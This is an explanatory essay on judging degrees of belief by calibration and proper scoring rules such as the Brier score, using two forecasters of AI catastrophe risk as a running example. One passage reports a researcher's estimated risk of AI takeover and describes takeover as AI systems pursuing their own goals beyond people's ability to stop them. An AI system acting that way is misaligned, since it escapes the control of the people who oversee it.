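# Reliability for degrees of belief: calibration and accuracy as standards of probabilistic expertise

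## Why a truth-ratio cannot measure a degree of belief

Reliabilism is a family of views in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to yield truth, such as good eyesight or careful arithmetic, and unjustified when it comes from one that tends to yield error, such as wishful thinking. They developed this view for beliefs that a person either has or lacks, but many opinions about the future come in degrees. A weather forecaster might give rain a probability of 70 percent, and a researcher might give an AI catastrophe 10 percent. Philosophers call these opinions degrees of belief, or credences. Credences are neither true nor false, so reliabilists cannot judge them by how often they are true and need another measure of how good they are.

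### Reliability as a share of truths

The classic statement of the view is *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), by the American philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman wanted to explain what makes a belief justified without using terms such as "evidence" or "good grounds", which are already evaluative. He first rejected some simpler proposals, including that a belief is justified if it could not possibly be false. His counterexample is a man called Humperdink, who learns from a bogus logician, Elmer Fraud, that any "either-or" statement with at least forty parts is very probably true. Humperdink meets such a statement, fails to notice that its seventh part is "I exist", and believes the statement because of Fraud's rule. His belief cannot be false, since he must exist to believe anything, but the way he formed it leaves it unjustified.

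Goldman proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that causes it, meaning roughly the tendency of that process to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection mostly produce true beliefs, while confused reasoning, guesswork, emotional attachment and hasty generalization produce false ones much of the time. Justification comes in degrees because reliability does. For example, someone who has a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing it is a goat than someone who glimpses it far off, because hasty looks at distant objects lead to error more often. Goldman set no exact threshold and did not require perfect reliability, so a justified belief can be false. He judged reasoning by how often its conclusions are true when its premises are true, since even good reasoning can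 lead from false premises to a false conclusion.

A process in this sense is a type, a way of forming beliefs that can occur repeatedly. Only a type can have a property such as producing true beliefs 80 percent of the time. Goldman saw a difficulty with describing a process so narrowly that it occurs only once, because its success rate can then only be 0 or 100 percent.

Jeffrey Dunn notes in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* that epistemologists largely agree on how to measure the reliability of a process that produces beliefs. They use its truth-ratio, which is the number of true beliefs it produces divided by the total number it produces. A birdwatcher who names 200 birds by their song and gets 184 right has a truth-ratio of 0.92. How high the ratio must be for a process to count as reliable is vague, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*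 (2008) it must surely be above one half, and presumably well above. Philosophers disagree about whether to count only the beliefs the process actually produces or also those it would produce in circumstances that never arise. Goldman thought the ordinary idea of justification was too vague to settle this.

The same measure applies to people as well as processes. In later work, Goldman defined an expert on a subject, roughly, as someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than most people do. He added that an expert must have a substantial number of true beliefs. If an astronomer has just discovered a distant planet and knows only three things about it, she knows more about it than anyone else but is hardly an expert yet. An expert also needs the skill to reach true answers to new questions. Goldman considered defining expertise by superior evidence instead, but he preferred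 truth, partly because people consult experts to get true answers.

He also explained how a layperson could recognize one. Few people can now judge whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to tell. The usual argument for trusting a track record is that if someone repeatedly answers such questions correctly in advance, a layperson can infer that she has some special way of knowing, without understanding what it is.

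Goldman let high degrees of belief in truths count alongside true beliefs. This covers an expert who is 95 percent sure of something true, but it helps little in assessing a forecaster who says 70 percent, and even less in assessing one who says 10 percent.

### What a credence is

A credence is a person's confidence in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Most philosophers who work with credences hold that a rational person's credences obey the axioms of probability. These axioms require that no credence is below 0, that a logical truth gets 1, and that when two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. So a credence in rain and a credence in no rain must add up to 1.

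The usual argument for the axioms relies on betting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person has a credence of 0.75 in some claim and 0.30 in its denial. If her credences set the prices she will pay, she pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. She spends $105 and collects $100 whether or not the claim is true. Critics reply that willingness to bet does not always match confidence, since a person who hates gambling may turn down a bet on something she is nearly sure of. Some defenders of the axioms have therefore looked for arguments that do not involve bets.

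Even where everyone accepts the probability axioms, they settle rather little, because they concern how one person's credences fit together. A person who gives a catastrophe a credence of 0.10 and its absence 0.90 obeys them, and so does a person who gives 0.01 and 0.99.

People use the word "probability" for credences, frequencies and objective chances. A frequency is a count of cases, such as rain on 12 of the last 40 days of a certain kind. An objective chance is a feature of a physical set-up, such as the tendency of a fair coin to land heads half the time. A credence is a person's degree of belief. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* separates them with the example of someone who flips a coin and slaps it against her wrist without looking. The coin has already landed, so the outcome is no longer a matter of chance. Her credence in heads is still 0.5 because she doesn't know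 how it landed, and looking would change her credence without changing the coin.

Goldman did not let himself use "probable" to mean "well supported by the evidence", because calling a belief well supported already involves a judgment about what one should believe. He did allow himself frequencies and physical tendencies, which are facts about the world. A reliabilist who follows him can therefore measure credences against what happens or against chances, but cannot begin by assuming that the right credence is the one the evidence supports.

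### A dry day after a 70 percent forecast

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain today, and the day stays dry. If she had believed outright that it would rain, her belief would be false and would count as one error. But her credence of 0.7 in rain left 0.3 for a dry day, so the dry day does not make it false, and rain would not have made it true. The proposition that it will rain is true or false, while 0.7 is how strongly she leaned towards it. After a year of daily forecasts she has 365 credences, none of them true or false, so the proportion that are true cannot measure her reliability.

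The ratio could be applied to her credence if it were an outright belief that *the probability of rain is 0.7*, since that belief would be true or false. Michael Titelbaum gives several reasons against treating credences this way in the opening chapter of Pettigrew and Weisberg's *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology* (2019). No single notion of probability easily fits every proposition a person can be more or less sure of. Children seem able to be more or less confident of things before they have any concept of probability. And a person can be unsure about a probability itself, for instance 60 percent confident that a coin's chance of heads is 0.7, so a credence remains even after the translation. Most theorists now take the number to describe the attitude rather than part of what the person believes. If "probability" here means objective chance, scoring her beliefs would also require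 knowing the true chance of rain on each of the 365 days, when the scorer can observe only whether it rained.

One could also try to save the truth-ratio by rounding the forecaster's credences to outright beliefs and counting as before. The Lockean thesis, which some philosophers hold, would allow this, since it says that to believe something outright is just to have a credence in it above a certain threshold. The thesis has a well-known problem with lotteries. Someone who knows that exactly one of 100 tickets will win has a credence of 0.99, for each ticket, that it will lose. With a threshold of 0.95, she believes of every ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one will win.

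Rounding is a worse problem for forecasts of rare events. Suppose one person gives each of 1,000 unlikely events a probability of 0.10, and another gives each a probability of 0.01. With a threshold of 0.8, both count as believing that each event will not happen. If 100 of the events happen, each person has 900 true beliefs out of 1,000, and if only 10 happen, each has 990. Their truth-ratios are equal however many events happen, even though 100 would match the first person's forecasts and 10 would match the second's. Raising the threshold to 0.95 does not help, because the first person then has no beliefs about whether the events will happen, and so no truth-ratio.

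The share of propositions that come true cannot measure how reliable credences are, because a higher share is not always better. Suppose a good forecaster gives rain a credence of 0.1 on certain days, and it rains on one in ten of them. Her credences match the frequency of rain exactly, yet a process whose outright beliefs were true only one time in ten would be very unreliable.

Dunn argues that the problem arises because the truth-ratio combines two merits. A process that produces mostly true outright beliefs brings the believer close to the truth, and its outputs are also a good guide to how things are. A process that produces credences can have one merit without the other. If it always issues 0.6, it can be right about how often things happen even though its credences are never close to 0 or 1. Philosophers who care most about the match between credences and frequencies measure calibration,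 while those who care most about closeness to the truth use scoring rules, which are formulas for how far a credence is from what happened. Both groups agree that a single outcome doesn't show whether a forecaster is good.

### Two forecasters and one event

The problem is most serious when the event can happen only once. Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Martin, estimate the probability that AI will cause the death of at least a tenth of humanity before the end of this century. Ruth says 10 percent and Martin says 1 percent. Each has a record of several hundred forecasts on ordinary questions, such as elections, prices and court rulings, mostly settled within a year. Both records are very good, and their forecasts are seldom far apart on the questions they have in common.

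Ruth and Martin disagree about AI more than the nine-percentage-point gap may suggest. Ruth's 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and Martin's 1% is odds of 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, Martin would need evidence eleven times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not to reach Ruth's probability. Anyone weighing the cost of a precaution against the expected number of deaths would also expect ten times as many deaths using Ruth's probability as using Martin's.

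AI researchers make statements of this kind in public. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the danger of an AI takeover looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He put it significantly higher than 10 percent if developers go ahead without precautions that would slow them down substantially. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that he was giving his own view and not the board's. In a lecture in Toronto the week before, which Wells (2026) quotes at length in *Driverless*, Christiano said that in a takeover AI systems pursue their own goals and are in charge, and people who want to stop them cannot.

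Christiano's figures are the same as Ruth's and Martin's, but his claim concerns loss of control, which need not kill a tenth of humanity, and it covers a single year. If that year ends without a takeover, his 10 percent will be no more false than the forecaster's 0.7 was on the dry day, and anyone who said 1 percent will not have been proved right.

Ruth and Martin will probably both die before the century ends, so they cannot expect to learn the result. Anyone who has to choose between their numbers faces two questions. What would make a credence of 0.10, or of 0.01, reliable when the event happens once or never? Do forecasts on several hundred settled questions about elections and prices give any reason to trust either forecaster on this one?

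## Calibration: when stated probabilities match frequencies

In *Truth and probability* (1931), Frank Ramsey proposed judging an opinion by the mental habit that produced it. He wrote the essay in 1926, about fifty years before Goldman's, and it was published after his death. A habit is a regular way of moving from some sign to some degree of belief, such as expecting rain with a credence of 0.7 whenever the evening sky is overcast. In a passage that Dunn quotes, Ramsey praises or blames a habit according to whether its degree of belief is "near or far from the actual proportion in which the habit leads to truth". If rain follows seven overcast evenings in ten, 0.7 is the right credence, but if rain follows only three in ten, it is far too high. A dry day after a forecast of 0.7 therefore does not count against the forecaster if her habit is a good one.

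### Measuring the match

Calibration is the match that Ramsey described, applied to everything a forecaster says. She is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability she uses, that same share of the propositions she gives it to are true. To measure how far she falls short, a scorer sorts her forecasts into groups by stated probability and finds the truth-ratio of each group. He subtracts the stated probability from the truth-ratio, squares the difference, and averages the squares, giving larger groups more weight:

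C = Σ (nⱼ/N) × (rⱼ − bⱼ)²

Here N is the total number of forecasts, bⱼ is the probability that defines a group, nⱼ is the number of forecasts in the group, and rⱼ is the share of those forecasts that came true. A score of 0 is perfect. The worst possible score, 1, is the score of someone who assigns probability 1 to things that never happen and 0 to things that always do.

Suppose Ruth used only four probabilities on 100 of her settled questions, with these results:

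| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Truth-ratio | Difference | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 6 | 0.15 | +0.05 | 0.4 × 0.0025 = 0.0010 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.2 × 0.0025 = 0.0005 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.2 × 0.0100 = 0.0020 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 17 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.2 × 0.0025 = 0.0005 |
| All | 100 | 40 | | | 0.0040 |

The groups depend only on the number she stated, so an election and a court ruling belong together if she gave both 0.7. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* describes a different version, from Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony, that compares a credence with the frequency of truth among relevantly similar propositions, which may include imagined ones.) Real forecasters say 0.62 one day and 0.64 the next. If no number recurs, every group has one member and a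 truth-ratio of 0 or 1, which makes the comparison useless. Scorers therefore round the forecasts or group nearby ones first.

In Ruth's 0.7 group, which looks like her worst, 12 of the 20 events happened, and a perfect match would have been 14. Chance could easily produce this gap. If each event really had a 0.7 chance of happening, independently of the others, the number that happened would have a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 2 events, which is a tenth of the group. Exactly 14 would happen only 19 percent of the time, and 12 or fewer would happen 23 percent of the time. The result also fits a forecaster who is badly overconfident. If each event had a chance of only 0.5, the probability of exactly 12 happening would be 12.0 percent, compared with 11.4 percent at 0.7, so the result gives almost no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

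Larger groups reduce the noise, but only in proportion to the square root of their size. Reducing the standard deviation from ten percentage points to five takes 84 forecasts at 0.7, and reducing it to one point takes 2,100. Noise also inflates the total score. If every probability in the table were the exact chance of the event, and the events were independent, Ruth's score would average 0.006 rather than 0. Her actual score of 0.004 is slightly better than that, so the table gives no sign that she is miscalibrated.

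Some calibration failures are far too large for noise to explain. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote figures from psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. The optimists gave probabilities of 65 percent to rosy scenarios that occurred 15 percent of the time, while the pessimists gave 70 percent to bleak ones that occurred 12 percent of the time.

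Other forecasters do much better. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, studied 2,860 people who forecast world events over three years in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 3 percent, and by only 1 percent among people who had both training and a team. These results are noisier than one would expect from 494,552 forecasts, because the forecasts covered only 344 questions, so a single surprising election result could count against more than a thousand of them at once.

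### Ways to be calibrated cheaply

In 1986 Goldman considered using calibration to measure the reliability of degrees of belief. He called a set of credences well calibrated if, for each number, the truth-ratio of the propositions given that credence is approximately that number. He dropped the idea because of a counterexample. Suppose 70 percent of all the propositions a woman has an opinion about are true, and she gives every one of them a credence of 0.7. She is perfectly calibrated, though she is as confident of the absurd propositions as of the obvious ones. Goldman thought it clearly wrong to call her perfectly reliable. Teddy Seidenfeld raised the same problem in 1985. Dunn, who defends calibration as the measure of reliability, answers Goldman partly by also counting the credences she would form in nearby possible situations, which might show that her match was luck.

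The same counterexample applies to forecasts. Forty of Ruth's 100 events happened, so someone who had said 0.4 every time would have a calibration score of 0 and would beat her on calibration. He would need to know how often such events happen, but nothing about any particular one. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give an example with weather that alternates strictly between rain and sun. One forecaster gives a 100 percent chance of rain before each rainy day and 0 percent before each dry one, while another says 50 percent every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella. A third forecaster who says 90 percent before rain and 10 percent before sun gets a calibration score of 0.01, which is worse than the score of the forecaster who always says 50 percent.

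A person can guarantee a perfect calibration score without knowing the base rate if, whenever she has a credence in a proposition, she also has one in its negation. Exactly half of the propositions are then true, so she can give all of them a credence of 0.5. Dunn accepts that these credences are perfectly reliable, and compares them to outright beliefs such as "either a tiger is running toward me or it isn't". Someone who believed only such things would never be wrong, but she would lack information. Dunn also considers whether a person who cares about calibration must therefore retreat to 0.5. She can be certain that doing so would never give her a worse score. But if she thinks that 80 percent of the propositions she gives 0.8 are true, and 20 percent of those she gives 0.2, she already expects a perfect score and has no reason to change.

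Forecasters can also improve their calibration by stating numbers they do not believe. Ruth's 0.7 group is two events short. If she now says 0.7 about seven things she is certain of, such as the sun rising on each of the next seven days, 19 of the 27 events in the group will have happened, which is 0.704. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the British statistician Philip Dawid grants that such cheating can work to a limited extent, but adds that it may fail if the scorer checks other sets of forecasts. A scorer who checked only the sunrise forecasts would find that all seven events happened, though Ruth gave each a probability of 0.7.

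### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Dawid's main result is a proof that a coherent Bayesian forecaster must be certain (assign probability 1) that her forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. Such a forecaster starts with a probability for every possible sequence of future weather, obeys the probability axioms, and updates by Bayes' rule as each day's weather comes in. The result assumes that she believes every probability she states.

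The argument begins with a scorer who chooses which days to check, using any rule that relies only on what the forecaster knows the day before. He might choose days when her forecast is close to 0.7, or days that follow rain. Her error on each chosen day is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) minus her forecast. If she forecasts 0.7, the error is 0.3 if it rains and −0.7 if it stays dry. The expected error under her own probabilities is therefore 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. This is true whatever has happened before, because her forecast already takes the past into account.

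She must therefore regard her errors as uncorrelated, like winnings from a series of fair bets. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average error over k days has a variance of at most 1/(4k). Its standard deviation is then at most 0.05 after 100 chosen days and at most 0.005 after 10,000. Dawid used the martingale convergence theorem, a result about fair games, to show that if the checking goes on forever, the average error shrinks to 0 with probability 1. The average error is the share of rainy days minus the average forecast, so on the days when she says about 0.7, she must expect the share of rainy days to settle at about 0.7.

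Every probability in this argument is the forecaster's own, so the result does not depend on the actual weather. In a comment published with Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane gave the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on all odd-numbered days and on no even-numbered ones. She is coherent and certain of her own calibration, but the first dry odd-numbered day will prove her wrong. If Martin says he is confident that his forecasts are calibrated in the long run, he is only stating a belief that coherence already requires of him.

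Dawid thought the result was a problem for the theory of coherence. Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum is as likely to exceed as not. After several years, the maximum has exceeded her figure on 80 percent of days. Most people would advise her to raise her figures. But she knew her record when she named tonight's figure, and she still considers it an even bet. If she is coherent, she has to treat the record as an extraordinary run of luck. If she corrects her figure because of the record, she admits that it was not her real opinion, or that her opinions were inconsistent. Dawid concluded that a forecaster should revise or replace her probabilities when their record is bad, as a hospital would with a diagnostic program, even if that makes her incoherent.

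Kadane was less troubled by the theorem because it is about an infinite future, and no finite record can contradict it. He thought it reasonable to expect that, over such a future, one would learn everything there is to learn about the next day's rain. He added that nobody could write down probabilities for every future discovery and its effect on her forecasts. Dawid had left open the possibility of a coherent forecaster who corrects herself from her own record and so can never be miscalibrated. Oakes (1985) proved that no such forecaster exists. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* strengthens the point by proving that, in a topological sense of "most", any given Bayesian forecaster is not calibrated on most of the sequences she might meet.

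A coherent forecaster will in fact become calibrated if the world follows a pattern she has allowed for. Dawid's example is a forecaster who thinks that every day has the same unknown chance of rain and starts with no view about what it is. After r rainy days out of n she forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2), so 30 rainy days in the first 98 lead her to say 0.31. If the frequency of rain settles down, her forecasts settle at the same value, and she ends up calibrated. This happens even if her theory is false and rain comes in spells, because she has learned the base rate. A scorer who checks only the days that follow a rainy day would catch her mistake, since it rains on more of them than she forecasts.

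### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

This forecaster still relies on the frequency of rain stabilizing. The statistician Dean Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can achieve calibration in the long run without that assumption, provided she can choose her forecasts partly at random. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather and tries to ruin her calibration, and they prove that she can win whatever he does. The mathematician Sergiu Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review on the ground that the result "cannot be true". It was published seven years after the technical report.

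A forecaster who does not randomise cannot guarantee calibration, because an opponent who can work out her forecast in advance can make it rain whenever she says less than 0.5 and keep it dry otherwise. In every group of days with the same forecast, the frequency of rain then differs from the forecast by at least 0.5. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) traces arguments of this kind to Oakes and Dawid. If the forecaster randomises, the opponent may know her method and her whole record, but he has to fix each day's weather before he learns which number she has drawn.

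Hart found a short proof in 1995. He begins with an easier task, in which the opponent announces his plan before the forecaster replies. The plan may involve chance, for example rain with probability 0.8 after a dry day and 0.3 after a wet one. She only has to state the probability that the plan gives for each day, rounded to the nearest number on a fixed list. Over enough days, the frequency of rain on the days that share a forecast will match that forecast, apart from rounding and a little noise. So she has a good reply to every plan.

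Having a good reply to each plan does not usually mean that one reply is good against every plan. As Hart notes, every child has a mother, but no woman is the mother of all children. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 justifies the step here. It covers games between two players who each have finitely many options and may choose among them at random. In such a game, if player A can secure a given result whenever she knows player B's plan, she also has a single randomised strategy that secures it on average against all his plans. The forecasting game is finite because it lasts a fixed number of days and the forecaster chooses from a fixed list, so she has a strategy that keeps her calibrated whatever the weather.

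Hart also showed that, with a list of N evenly spaced probabilities, N³ days are enough to keep the expected average absolute gap between forecasts and frequencies to at most 1/N. With ten probabilities, a thousand days guarantee an expected average gap of at most ten percentage points, with half of that limit allowed for rounding and half for noise. With twenty probabilities, 8,000 days are enough to lower the limit to five points.

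The minimax proof shows that a strategy exists without describing one, but Foster and Hart point to extremely simple procedures, including one they call forecast hedging. Suppose Ruth has made 20 forecasts of 0.7, of which 12 came true, and 20 of 0.6, of which 14 came true. The first group is 2 events short and the second has 2 too many, a total imbalance of 4. She can make her next forecast without knowing what the question is, by tossing a coin to choose between 0.6 and 0.7. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.6 raises the total imbalance to 4.4 and a forecast of 0.7 lowers it to 3.7. If it doesn't happen, the totals are 3.4 and 4.7. The average is 4.05 in both cases, so her opponent gains nothing by choosing one outcome over the other. Spread over 41 forecasts instead of 40, the average imbalance per forecast drops from 0.100 to about 0.099.

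Later researchers have found that very little randomness is needed. Sham Kakade and Foster used a fixed forecasting method with a small random rounding of each forecast. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, need no randomness because they let the forecaster state a narrow interval instead of a single number. Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon (2024) apply the theory to machine learning in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences*. Their method keeps forecasts calibrated however the data change, and it can correct an existing forecaster without reducing its predictive performance.

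### Calibration as a mark of expertise

Foster and Vohra's theorem shows that we cannot infer knowledge of a subject from calibration alone, since a person could have one without the other. It does not show that well-calibrated people are ignorant. The theorem's forecaster needs a long series of forecasts and has to learn each outcome before she makes later ones, so somebody who answers 100 questions at one sitting, with no feedback, cannot use her method. Human forecasters also do not normally toss a coin to choose between 60 and 70 percent. Foster and Hart conclude that one should test experts by the Brier score, which measures both calibration and how well the forecasts separate the cases.

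Poor calibration is better evidence of a fault than good calibration is of expertise. If a pundit gives many events a 65 percent chance and only 15 percent of them happen, something is wrong with the pundit's numbers. A reader may still be able to use them. In an example of Foster and Hart's, it rained on 40 percent of the days when the forecast was 70, so anyone who knows this can read 70 as 40. A correction like this would not help with the forecaster who says 50 percent every day while wet and dry days alternate, because the forecast is the same for both.

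Stricter tests, such as scoring a forecaster separately on even-numbered days or on days after rain, do not in general expose one who is ignorant. Foster and Vohra explain why in their 2011 survey. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that if a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of days, and would very probably pass anyone who stated the true chances, then a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it with the same probability by randomising. His proof has the same structure as Hart's, with a pass mark in place of the calibration score. But the ignorant forecaster may need enormous computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a test that is quick to run but that she could pass only by factoring large numbers, and in 2011 Foster and Vohra thought it unlikely that an efficient way to do this existed.

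Tests that compare forecasters with one another are more promising. The survey describes one by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, which checks whether each forecaster is calibrated on the cases where the others gave a particular probability. A forecaster who knows nothing has no guaranteed way of passing it. Suppose Ruth gave 0.3 and Martin gave 0.1 to the same 40 questions. Both may be calibrated over their whole records, but on these questions Ruth's figure implies about 12 events and Martin's about 4, and the results cannot match both. Ruth and Martin seldom disagree by that much on the questions they share, so their records contain few cases that could be used to decide between them.

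## Accuracy and proper scoring rules

In Foster and Hart's example, a forecaster who gives a 90 percent chance of rain before rainy days and 10 percent before sunny ones is closer to the truth every day than one who always says 50 percent, yet her calibration score is worse. James Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), treats this possibility as the main reason not to judge credences by calibration. He and many other philosophers judge them by accuracy, or closeness to the truth. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the proposition is true, or to 0 if it is false.

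Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, explains why closeness to the truth matters by borrowing Richard Jeffrey's distinction between guesses and estimates. Someone who guesses how many hits a baseball player will get in his next ten at-bats tries to name the exact number. If the player gets three, guesses of two and nine are equally wrong, but two is a much better estimate than nine because it is closer. It can even make sense to estimate 3.27 hits, though no player can get that number. For Joyce, outright beliefs are like guesses, while credences are estimates of a truth-value. A credence of 0.7 is never exactly right, but it is always closer to the truth than a credence of 1 in a false proposition.

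### Three scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a credence and an outcome into a number. In the formulas below, x is the credence, and v is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false.

| Rule | Formula | 0.7, and it happens | 0.7, and it doesn't | Better scores are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | \|v − x\| | 0.30 | 0.70 | lower |
| Brier | (v − x)² | 0.09 | 0.49 | lower |
| Log | ln x if true, ln(1 − x) if false | −0.36 | −1.20 | higher |

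The score for a whole record is the average of the scores for the individual forecasts. Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score for weather forecasts in 1950. Under all three rules, a person who becomes more confident of a truth gets a better score. The rules differ in how severely they penalize large errors. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while someone who gives probability 0 to an event that happens gets a log score of minus infinity.

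### Why the Brier score is proper and the linear score is not

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a person with coherent credences always expects her best score from reporting her actual credence, and a worse one from reporting anything else. Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery (2004) note that such rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest. To see that the Brier score has this property, let p be a forecaster's credence and x the number she reports. Her expected score is

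p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = x² − 2px + p = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

If a forecaster has credence p in an event and reports x, her expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (x − p)², where lower is better. Her report affects only the second term, which is smallest when x = p. With a credence of 0.7, she expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 0.7, 0.22 if she reports 0.6 or 0.8, and 0.30 if she reports 1. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, meaning that she expects the best score only if she reports her actual credence. The log score is also strictly proper. Its expected value is p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x), which is highest when p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), that is, when x = p.

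Her expected linear score is p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x, or p + (1 − 2p)x. With a credence of 0.7, this is 0.7 − 0.4x, which falls as x rises. She expects 0.42 if she says 0.7 and 0.30 if she says 1, so she does best by claiming to be certain. With any credence below one half, she does best by saying 0. Ruth and Martin would therefore both report 0 for an AI catastrophe, which would hide their disagreement.

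Economists care about propriety because they use scoring rules to pay forecasters. Joyce uses scoring rules to evaluate credences themselves, whether or not anyone reports them, and he doesn't assume that people choose their credences to get a good score. The linear score is still a problem for this use, because anyone with a credence of 0.7 would have to think certainty was better than their own credence.

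Goldman's account has this problem. He called the value of possessing truth "veritistic value", and Dunn points out that he measured it on the linear scale in several works. On that scale a credence of 0.7 in a truth is worth 0.7, so a person who thinks a claim 70 percent likely expects a score of 0.58 if she keeps that credence and 0.70 if she becomes certain of the claim. Michael DePaul (2004), in *Truth Consequentialism, Withholding and Proportioning Belief to the Evidence*, objected that this would require people to move to extreme credences, which he called "epistemic swashbuckling". He was arguing against the whole idea that possessing truth is the epistemic good. Dunn observes that he did not blame the scoring rule or consider replacing it with a proper one, which removes the incentive to become certain.

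Patrick Maher defended the linear score in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*. He criticized the conditions that Joyce had placed on measures of accuracy in 1998, and he regarded the plain difference between credence and truth-value as a natural measure. Joyce replied with the example of a fair die. Someone who gives each of the six faces a credence of 1/6 has a total linear score of 5/6 + 5 × 1/6, or about 1.67, whichever face comes up. Someone who gives every face a credence of 0 always has a lower, and therefore better, total of 1, even though he rules out every face while knowing that one of them will come up.

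### Accuracy as the one basic good

Accuracy-first epistemology is the view that only accuracy makes credences good in themselves, and that every rule of rational credence must be justified by its connection with accuracy. It is a version of what Goldman called veritism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism*, part of its appeal is that it can explain rules that other theories just assert. For instance, if respecting the evidence tends to make beliefs accurate, that is a reason to respect it.

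Joyce began this programme because he thought the betting argument for the probability axioms identified only a practical problem with incoherent credences, that they can lose a person money. He wanted to find something wrong with them as a picture of the world. Richard Pettigrew extended the programme in a 2016 book. UC Irvine's *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, a summary of his talk of the same title, lists four norms that he derives from accuracy: credences should obey the probability axioms, change by Bayesian conditioning on new evidence, match the objective chances when a person knows them, and spread evenly over the possibilities when she has no evidence.

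Each derivation uses a theorem to derive a norm from a measure of accuracy and a rule for choosing between options. Christopher Meacham doubts that accuracy alone can justify all of these norms. He argues that the choice rules in different derivations may conflict, and that some may bring in considerations besides accuracy.

### A pair of credences that always does worse

The best-known derivation is the dominance argument for the probability axioms. One set of credences dominates another if it is more accurate whatever turns out to be true. For example, a person might have a credence of 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. If it rains, her total Brier score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and if it stays dry, the total is the same. A person with 0.5 in each has a total of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 either way. The lower score means that the second person is more accurate whether or not it rains, so we can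 know that her credences are better without checking the weather.

Other coherent pairs also score better than 0.6 and 0.6. A person with credences x and 1 − x has a total score of 2(1 − x)² if it rains and 2x² if it doesn't. Both totals are below 0.52 when x is between about 0.4901 and 0.5099.

Joyce's own example is a person with credence 0.6 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation, which add up to only 0.8. This person's average Brier score is 0.10 if the proposition is true and 0.50 if it is false. With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, the scores would be 0.09 and 0.49. The correction in both examples is to subtract half of the excess over 1 from each credence, or add half of the shortfall to each if the sum is too low. If the sum is off by e, this improves the total score by exactly e²/2, whether the proposition is true or false.

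If we plot each pair of credences as a point, the coherent pairs lie on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which represent the two ways the truth could turn out. The total Brier score is the squared distance from a person's point to the endpoint that matches the truth. An incoherent pair lies off the line, and the correction moves it to the nearest point on the line. This reduces its squared distance from both endpoints by the square of the distance moved, by Pythagoras' theorem.

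This result extends beyond two propositions and the Brier score. Bruno de Finetti proved it for scores of the Brier type. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, gave conditions under which it also holds for other strictly proper rules. Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, extended a later version to rules that score a set of credences as a whole rather than just adding up the scores of its members.

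### Does the argument assume what it sets out to prove?

Alan Hájek objected in 2008 that arguments of this form are invalid as they stand. Their premise is a theorem that incoherent credences have some defect, such as being exposed to a sure loss or dominated by a rival, and their conclusion is that rational credences are coherent. This doesn't follow if coherent credences could have the same defect. Joyce conceded in 2009 that his earlier paper had not adequately defended the claim that nothing dominates coherent credences.

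Strict propriety fills this gap by ensuring that no rival is more accurate than a coherent person's credences in every possible case. If one were, she would have to expect it to be more accurate than her own credences, and under a strictly proper rule she never does. The argument therefore depends heavily on the choice of rule. In the die example, all-zero credences score better than the coherent ones under the linear score.

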